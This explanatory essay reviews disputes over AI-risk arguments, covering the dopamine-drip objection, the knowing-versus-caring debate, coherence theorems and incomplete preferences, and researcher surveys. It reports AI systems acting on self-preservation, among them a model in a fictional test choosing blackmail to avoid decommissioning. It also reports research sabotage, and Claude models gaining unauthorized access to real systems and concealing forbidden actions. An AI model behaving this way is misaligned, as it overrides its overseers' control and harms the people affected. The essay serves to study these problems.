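Karnofsky asked why an advanced AI would be an agent. Many newcomers accept that it will be one and ask why it would misunderstand its instructions so badly. In one familiar warning, people tell a superintelligent machine to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. They argue that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity should be able to see that nobody meant that.

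Specialists usually answer that understanding an instruction is different from wanting to carry it out as intended. That is true, but some critics say the specialists' argument used to depend on machines being bad at understanding what people value. The two sides have argued about this since 2023 without settling it.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, had already published on self-improving AI by 2012. That year he argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to know which end of a weapon to point at its enemies. He concluded that such a machine would never become powerful enough to be a threat.

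In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discussed an example from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute FAQ, in which a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" might still rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, yet the institute called the machine superintelligent.

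Bill Hibbard had made the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a neural network that learns to recognize smiling human faces and also responds to tiny molecular smiley faces. A superintelligence whose goal was to satisfy this network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that even a million training pictures might not rule out molecular smiley faces if none of the pictures showed one. The machine could know the difference and still have a goal that either kind of face would satisfy.

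Loosemore thought such stories assumed an AI that reasons from explicit propositions and never doubts its conclusions. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan must result from a design error, it could not coherently reply that it didn't care. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

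He preferred designs in which many small elements adjust to one another at once, so that no single rule decides everything. He argued that the only working general intelligences, about seven billion people, were of this kind rather than the logical kind. He had a point about the design, since today's language models are neural networks, which he considered closer to the kind he preferred.

But a machine can doubt all its beliefs about the world without doubting its goal, so the contradiction Loosemore described doesn't arise. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that he was really describing goal infallibility. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample as closely as possible. When the programmers protest, the nanny learns that they want something else, but this doesn't affect whether the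 chemistry matches. The protest would matter if the goal referred to what the programmers wanted, as it does in the off-switch game.

But Loosemore was right about how the institute had told the story. A machine successfully designed to be benevolent would not put people in jars. The institute must have meant that the designers gave it a rule they mistook for benevolence. In later online arguments, Loosemore said that the machine in the scenario sincerely wanted to make people happy, and complained that his critics kept changing this. They answered that giving it that goal was the hard part. The story had hidden this difficulty by describing the goal in ordinary words that did not match the machine's actual goal.

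### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for the institute, gave the best-known answer to Loosemore in 2013, which was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what we want, perhaps better than we do. But this understanding would be part of its picture of the world, and the orthogonality thesis implies that its goals could still differ from what we want.

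Bensinger argued that we can't just program the machine to do what we mean, because somebody has to write the first version of the program, which he called the seed, before it is intelligent enough to understand that instruction. The programmers therefore have to write down criteria for what they want. If the criteria are slightly wrong, the machine will end up with slightly wrong goals. It will eventually understand the mistake but will have no reason to correct it. The programmers also can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it won't exist yet.

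His answer separates three claims that the newcomer's question runs together:

1. The machine understands what people value.
2. Its developers can point its motivation at that understanding.
3. It acts on those values, even in situations that nobody foresaw.

The newcomer goes straight from the first claim to the third. Bensinger accepted the first and considered the second unsolved.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore disagreed about one way to achieve the second. In 2011 Yudkowsky had called it an extremely good idea to include code that checks the machine's goals against what its programmers say they intended. But he warned that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them first. His objection holds if the check is a rule that every action must obey, but not if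 approval is a quantity to maximize, which is the case Yudkowsky warned about.

Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the second possibility. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until events match the future its user has specified. The device has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. A burning beam falls and kills the user as he reaches for the button, so he never presses it and this future scores well.

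Bensinger's argument about timing has its own hidden premise, that programmers write the goal first and the machine learns to understand people later. Developers of language models roughly reverse this order. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns a great deal about what people value, and then train it to behave in certain ways. So they can use an instruction like "do what we mean" when the model already has some idea what it means. This doesn't make the second claim true, because training rewards behavior, and different motives can produce the same behavior. But anyone defending the claim that the genie won't care now needs a reason that doesn't depend on programmers writing the goal first.

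### What had the older argument assumed?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI, argued that the institute's researchers should have become more optimistic, because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an ordinary person.

Barnett accepted that the institute had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. His claim concerned value identification, the problem of producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. A machine that understands values doesn't automatically provide such a function, since it might lie or refuse to answer. But people could ask GPT-4 whether a plan was acceptable and usually get a sensible reply. Barnett concluded that one part of alignment, which the institute had treated as hard, was close to solved, though he did not say that alignment as a whole was easy.

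One of his sources was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, who ran the institute. Soares imagined Mickey Mouse programming a broom to fill a cauldron, with a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom floods the workshop. One problem Soares identified was that the score left out much of what Mickey cared about, such as not flooding the workshop and not killing anyone. A language model could have supplied many of the things the score left out.

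Barnett also cited Arbital's page on fully updated deference, the source of the main objection to the off-switch game. According to that page, we would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. A simpler function that learned the answer from evidence might suffice, but as of 2017 critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one. Barnett thought the page might be describing something far better than human judgment, which he didn't think humanity needed to survive. Or it might mean that even a function about as good as human judgment was an unsolved problem in 2017, which was his point.

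Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into a machine's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that the institute had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on predictions to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them, but a lack of good bearings isn't why nobody can build one. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* pointing out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. He said the essay was about how complicated human values are, and so about how much a machine's preferences would have to include, not what the machine could understand.

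In his 2013 answer, Bensinger says outright that the machine would understand us, which supports Yudkowsky on this point. But he also says that programmers must specify the right goal in detail before the machine becomes superintelligent, and that they don't know how, which supports Barnett.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a more substantial defense of the institute's view. He argued that people's answers to moral questions are not the same as their values. If a powerful machine searches for whatever gets the most approving answers, it will find outcomes that sound good but are terrible. GPT-4 might judge ordinary plans well, but optimizing for its approval could still be dangerous, because a strong optimizer would look for the strange cases GPT-4 gets wrong. Barnett's evidence shows that a model can judge outcomes, but not that its judgments would stay reliable under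 that kind of search.

Wentworth was confident that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have agreed with this account in 2016, but he admitted that none of them had explained it particularly clearly. He thought most of the published arguments used imperfect analogies to explain a complicated set of ideas.

### Why the old premise is hard to recover

The stories about genies and brooms could rest on any of several premises. One is that machines won't understand human values until they are too powerful to correct. Another is that nobody will have a usable measure of those values by then. A third is that people will have such a measure but won't know how to make a machine pursue it safely. Language models are strong evidence against the first premise and some evidence against the second, but are much less informative about the third. Because the stories leave the premise open, readers could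 supply whichever one seemed most natural.

Everyone in the dispute has now seen a language model answer moral questions, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside to recover what a text from 2007 or 2017 originally meant. The business students who had seen the 1980 earnings had the same trouble. Without either side being dishonest, defenders can remember the version of the argument that survived, and critics can read a failed prediction into a sentence whose writer meant something else.

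Even if both sides agreed that the institute had considered value identification unsolved, they would still have to decide how much this mattered. A researcher who thought in 2016 that it made up half the difficulty of alignment should have updated a good deal after GPT-4, while one who thought it made up one percent should have updated very little. Nobody seems to have written down a figure. The space the institute gave to the complexity of human values suggests that it mattered, but writers also spend more time on whatever is easiest to explain, and Wentworth considered the rest of the problem very hard to explain.

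The passages support Barnett's narrow claim that the institute treated finding a usable description of human values as a separate unsolved problem. They don't show that the argument for danger depended on that problem. The argument can still rest on the difficulty of making a machine pursue the right values, and the version its defenders now give doesn't need the disputed premise that those values are hard to describe.

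### Do models act on what they know?

Current models describe human values well, so the more useful question is whether training makes them act on this knowledge in situations the training did not cover. Barnett later argued that language models carry out what people intend and don't merely predict it. This is mostly true in everyday use, but the exceptions show that a model can sometimes recognize that an action is wrong and take it anyway.

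Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such exceptions at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one fictional test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. One model noted that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decided to do it because decommissioning would stop it from pursuing its goal. This looks like Bensinger's genie, though Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do.

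They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
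| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second row, the model saw about 10,000 cases in which an AI behaved well in situations much like the test, and its behavior hardly improved. It improved far more when the examples included reasons. The last row is the best evidence that training can carry over to new situations, because the model only gave advice during training but had to face the dilemma itself and act in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

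A low rate of misbehavior on a test does not always mean the model has changed more broadly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests they weren't just memorizing it. Even so, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?", and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. A model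 can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully treating those values as its own.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, finds that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

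Some of these incidents happened during security tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times, after a mistake in setting up a test gave them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and also to motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The incidents show that models which can discuss ethics at length may still set it aside to finish a task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so we can't tell from these incidents how often this would happen in ordinary use.

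Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the experiments, since Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out, and Kutasov and colleagues found some training that generalized well and some that didn't. It is also unclear how long the gains last. They survived further reinforcement learning in the experiments, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful. Training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks by any means would be a harder test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a study in which AI agents developed fixes for misbehavior, did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

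Researchers also disagree about how well a machine has to absorb human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely. Such systems mainly need to be motivated to reject opportunities to go rogue, and their values could otherwise be somewhat strange without causing a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue any particular one of its concepts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written first for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

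## The theorems said to show that capable agents maximize utility

The stories about genies and dopamine drips depend on the assumption that a superintelligence will maximize something. Alignment writers have often defended this assumption by citing coherence theorems, which they said show that an agent either maximizes expected utility or will sometimes throw away things it values. A capable agent would presumably stop doing that, and so become a maximizer.

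Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that nobody has proved that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. The results people cite either have nothing to do with such losses, concern only beliefs, or assume that the agent can compare any two options. Economists had questioned that assumption for sixty years, but most accounts of the theorems written for people interested in AI left it out.

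### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The robot in the off-switch game compared its options by their expected utility.

Most agents don't come with such numbers attached. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when we can describe an agent as if it had them. They considered choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and used four axioms:

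- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y when everything else about the two lotteries is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

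We can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem has nothing to do with whether anyone can exploit the agent.

### Money pumps

Writers add an argument about exploitation to show that a capable agent will satisfy the axioms. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. It then has what it started with, minus three pennies, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump.

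Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with a person who keeps paying for taxi rides between cities. It presents this as one instance of a large family of coherence theorems that all point to the same properties. The argument that many readers took from such accounts runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
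2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will maximize expected utility.
4. Agents that maximize expected utility pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

### Shah's twitching robot

The first well-known criticism came from inside the field and concerned the final inference. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah accepted that an agent that deviates from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, but argued that we can infer very little from this about what the agent will do.

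A robot that only twitches can be described as maximizing a utility function. The function gives a score of 1 to whatever movement the robot makes in each situation and 0 to every other movement, so the robot always gets the highest possible score. But the robot isn't trying to achieve anything, and it won't resist anyone who tries to switch it off. A function like this can be written for any behavior.

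It works because the utility function can score the robot's movements instead of their effects on the world. Money pump arguments have the same weakness. Thornley later gave the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavors, but not if it cares about making that sequence of trades. So the argument also needs the premise that advanced AI systems will care mainly about outcomes.

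Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence still matters once a system cares about outcomes to some degree. A system that pursues them inconsistently gets less of what it wants, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. This is plausible, but it applies only if the system already cares about outcomes. Training may well make it care, since developers reward systems for completing tasks, and a system that keeps undoing its own work completes fewer of them. That would be a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it rests on how developers train AI, not on a theorem. Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI risk relies on similar reasons, so it can survive Shah's criticism.

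### Two ways to have no preference

Thornley challenged the step that Shah had accepted. He compared the theorems that alignment writers cite with what those writers say about them. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they apply only to an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to what the writers claim, because it shows that an agent avoids dominated strategies only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

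Completeness requires that an agent with no preference between two options value them equally. This can look trivial, since an agent that has to choose will choose something, but Thornley points out that an agent can also lack a preference without valuing the options equally. A small bonus can tell the two cases apart. Most people don't care which of two pots they get if each holds ten $1 bills. If you add an eleventh bill to one pot, they will want that one, so they valued the pots equally. But you might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody added a dollar to the egg. If you had valued them equally, the dollar would have made you prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness.

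Gaps seem to leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose it owns the egg and a dollar. Someone offers it the album for both, and it accepts because it has no preference. They then offer it the egg back for the album, and it accepts again. The agent now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both by refusing to trade. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997.

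However, the agent's preferences allowed these trades but did not require them. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg with the dollar when it accepted the album. It likes the egg alone less than the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It thus avoids the pump even though its preferences still have the gap.

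| What the agent has turned down | Choice it now faces | Allowed by its preferences | Allowed by the rule too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Album or egg | Either | Either |
| Egg with a dollar | Album or egg | Either | Album only |

Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to take something it likes less than the alternative, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can think ahead. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it liked both of them less than X, it would foresee this and take X. So if it goes on, it must like at least one of them, say Y, no less than X. The rule may then forbid Z because the agent likes it less than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Z to Y. But since it prefers X to Z, transitivity would then mean it preferred X to Y, which contradicts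 its liking Y no less than X.

The original rule needed a correction. Suppose an agent turns down $100 for an even chance of $300 and loses. If it is then offered $99, the rule requires it to refuse, because it has already turned down $100. A commenter raised this kind of case, and Thornley limited the rule to cases where the agent hasn't learned the outcome of any gamble between the two choices.

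### Was it just pedantry?

The title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* annoyed many readers on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish much of their work. One of them called it plainly wrong because, he said, the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. He compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved one such theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and nobody denies that it is a theorem just because its assumptions don't always hold.

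Another commenter answered that Arrow's assumptions would matter if somebody used his theorem to show that all elections must go badly. The theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Similarly, nobody needs to mention completeness when the agents clearly have complete preferences, but alignment writers were using the theorems to predict what unknown future machines would be like.

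Shah made the complaint more carefully. He agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but said that anyone who puts a theorem into English has to leave out some of its conditions. A writer should keep the conditions that readers might dispute, so I think even a short account should have mentioned completeness. Specialists had disputed it for decades, and most readers had no way of knowing that.

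Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing step himself by swapping any two goods an agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction completed a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object. An agent that valued the goods equally would have no reason to object, but an agent following Thornley's rule would. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that the agent could be as powerful as Yudkowsky liked and still have gaps in its preferences. Yudkowsky asked to see what such an agent would do. That was a fair request, since an abstract example with options A and B doesn't show that anyone would build a useful machine this way.

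The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had made a more thorough case for completeness in a 2022 book on money pumps. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so once the egg and the dollar are no longer on offer, having turned them down can't make it irrational to take the egg alone. If he is right, Thornley's rule has no basis in rationality, and the agent's preferences must be at fault.

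But Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, while alignment writers want to predict what machines will do. A machine with a memory could follow the rule whether or not rationality allows it, and would have a reason to, since the rule protects it from losses. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they can't be used until completeness has been established.

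### Would the gaps last?

A different reply accepts that an agent can have gaps in its preferences but denies that they would last. John Wentworth, who defended the institute's view of human values, had earlier proposed modeling such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee prefers one option to another only if its members agree. Consistent with this model, *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that without completeness, a set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, rather than the single one that a maximizer needs.

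In Wentworth's proposal, the committee trades only for something it strictly prefers. This stops the pump with the egg and the album, but it can make the committee too cautious. Suppose the committee has the egg, and someone offers to trade the album for it, then give back the egg plus a dollar in return for the album. The committee refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

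Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, which might push a committee toward complete preferences. For example, say one member of a committee wants apples and the other wants bananas. Someone offers the committee three bananas for an apple, and later three apples for a banana. Each trade hurts one member, so the committee refuses both, even though accepting both would have left it with two more apples and two more bananas. The members therefore have a reason to agree in advance on how much of one fruit they would trade for the other. The more such agreements they make, the more the committee behaves as if it had a single utility function.

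*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) uses theorems to dispute the claim that such agents must follow dominated strategies. Roughly, Petersen's agent compares whole plans at the start, rules out any plan that is worse than another available one, and then sticks to one of the remaining plans. An agent that saw both fruit trades coming would not refuse both, because accepting both would get it more of each fruit. It could still plan to accept only one, and it would not have to decide how many bananas an apple is worth.

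A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent gives up much of its freedom to choose as soon as it picks a plan. Thornley's own rule has a related weakness. He acknowledged that an agent following it will have to act as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down a wide enough variety of options, though this might take a very long time or never happen. So the theorems don't force an agent to complete its preferences, but nobody has shown that a capable AI system would keep them incomplete through years of training and use.

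Whether capable agents must have complete preferences matters for whether we can shut them down. Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, even when either option is made slightly better. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources on avoiding shutdown. The proposal could not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences, so accepting that premise as a technicality meant overlooking a possible way to make AI safer.

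### How the premise got lost

The economist Robert Aumann published a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, and academics have continued to question the axiom since. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022), a commentary on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, calls completeness "normatively dubious". Gustafsson has defended completeness but still thinks people who violate it are worth studying. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a standard principle for comparing gambles in cases where preferences are incomplete.

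Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and Karnofsky had found that a later Omohundro paper assumed AI systems are agents. In the 2007 paper, Omohundro said he had derived von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by assuming that an agent has no vulnerabilities, instead of assuming their axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom. Thornley's appendix quotes more than a dozen papers, posts and talks that repeat the claim in some form. These include both Shah's criticism and Grace's reply to it, which shows that people can examine an argument closely and still repeat an error in one of its steps.

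One of the quotations suggests how this can happen. Yudkowsky wrote in a debate that other people would have to do homework exercises to understand utility as he did, and that he didn't know how to prescribe them. He had tried once or twice to explain it in writing and failed. Like the surgeons, he had practiced something until he could no longer fully explain it, and his readers had trouble telling which parts of his confidence came from a proof and which from experience.

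Some insiders had seen parts of the problem. Wentworth had written about incomplete preferences. Shah had written in a 2018 post that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences at all, and he told Thornley that this was the same objection in plain English. But neither had stated the error as directly as Thornley did during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. His LessWrong profile describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford who had mostly worked on the moral importance of future generations. He was an adjacent expert, with enough training to know that having no preference between two things isn't the same as valuing them equally. A novice could have asked whether an AI has to rank everything, but would have had trouble resisting the answer that it has to choose something.

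At least some introductory accounts are now clearer. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains near the start that such theorems make assumptions about preferences and then prove that expected utility can represent those preferences.

### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout?

Two other philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, looked for a hidden premise in the meaning of a word. Their paper *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) examines the argument for AI risk, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI will become more intelligent than people and escape their control.

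Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the claim that AI will surpass us and the orthogonality thesis. In the first, it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the word has the general meaning in both, a superintelligence might reconsider a foolish goal, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. If it has the instrumental meaning in both, it is less clear that the machine would be the kind of superintelligence that threatens humanity. Berry found the same sort of problem among the networking engineers.

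The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year that the argument still holds despite this objection. A defender can use the instrumental meaning throughout, since a machine that is much better than people at achieving its goals could overpower them without being wise about which goals to have. It could also examine its goals and still keep them, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

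I find this reply mostly convincing, but it relies on the premise that thinking about a goal doesn't by itself tend to improve it. Some philosophers reject that premise because they believe anyone who fully understands a moral reason will be moved by it. The model that recognized its plan as blackmail and went ahead anyway is weak evidence against their view, though it may only have been playing a part in a story.

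## Researchers and forecasters asked to judge the argument

Karnofsky, Loosemore and Thornley each published a specific objection. People with vaguer doubts seldom write them up, so published criticism is a poor guide to which steps most informed listeners find unconvincing. Several researchers have tried to find out by presenting the argument to larger groups and recording which steps people rejected. Most of the people they asked were experts in building AI systems or forecasting world events who had not worked on alignment.

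### What machine-learning researchers said in 2022

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Gates picked 92 from people who had submitted papers to two of the field's main conferences and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. Most had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

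Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive with orders to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers have trouble turning wishes like these into something a machine can optimize. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that a very intelligent AI would be dangerous because it wouldn't pursue quite the goals its designers intended.

Of the 95 who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. The 55 includes anyone who agreed even once, so it probably overstates how many were convinced. A second question, about whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, got similar answers, with 55 accepting the argument at some point and 51 rejecting it.

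Each of the commonest objections to the first argument denies something that the argument needs:

| Objection | What the argument has to assume |
|---|---|
| Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI | Normal development won't solve it before the systems become dangerous |
| Developers will test systems and fix what they find | Tests will miss the problem, or developers will release the system anyway |
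| Nobody will give a system an objective that causes this | Developers won't know how to give it a safe one |
| Alignment doesn't have to be perfect | Small errors in a system's goals can lead to disaster |
| People have alignment problems too | A misaligned machine could do far more harm than a misaligned person |

The fourth objection exposes a gap in the sentence Gates read out. A navigation app that picks a slightly slow route also fails to do exactly what its designers intended, but it puts nobody in danger. Carlsmith's version of the argument avoids this problem because it covers only systems that would seek power in ways nobody intended, whatever other flaws they have. Carlsmith also allows for some testing, since he says these systems will look good enough to deploy. On these two points, the researchers had mostly found gaps in a one-sentence explanation, and a longer version already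 dealt with them.

It is harder to say what the first objection exposed. The analysts who sorted the answers warned that this category was very mixed. It could include both someone who thinks companies can't sell AI without aligning it and someone who thinks there will be centuries to work on the problem, and they would need different replies.

One person did most of the sorting, with some help and corrections from Gates, and nobody checked it all systematically. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested. The list of objections is therefore more reliable than any ranking of them.

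Unfamiliarity with the field doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, and those who had heard of it were only a little more likely to agree.

Five or six months later, Gates's team emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new in their work because of it. Roughly 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 45% of those who had. The team didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, so some may have become more confident that the argument was wrong.

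### Does skepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Severin Field turned the interviews into a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements that people could agree or disagree with. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% responded. The table shows six of the statements, and its last three columns give average answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

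| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
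| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About a third of these experts held the belief behind the newcomer's question about the off switch, so some people who know about computers hold it too. The percentages in the third and last rows (43% and 77%) add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should worry about them.

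The differences between professions are not very reliable. All the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13 divided by 7, for example), which suggests that they come from only seven people. Many of the safety researchers in the sample had also been on the same fellowship as Field.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned. But Field compared only the statements whose answers correlated most strongly, so the two clusters look more distinct than they would if all nine statements were included.

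Even so, the tool cluster suggests that the argument depends most on the premise that AI will have goals. Someone who doubts this has no reason to think that AI would resist being switched off, and so little reason to fear a takeover. Karnofsky had asked about this premise in 2012, and 37% of the respondents still rejected it.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. The abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Elsewhere in the paper, 63% are unfamiliar with it. The two figures do not add up to 100% because they come from different parts of a five-point scale:

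| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never heard of it, or only heard of it | 63% |
| Know a little about it | about 16% |
| Know a fair amount about it, or know it well | 21% |

So the abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of the idea is wrong. In fact, 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the others had heard the name. The idea was still much less familiar than the alignment problem, which 47% knew fairly well or very well.

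People who knew the terms were less likely to be skeptics. Among those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

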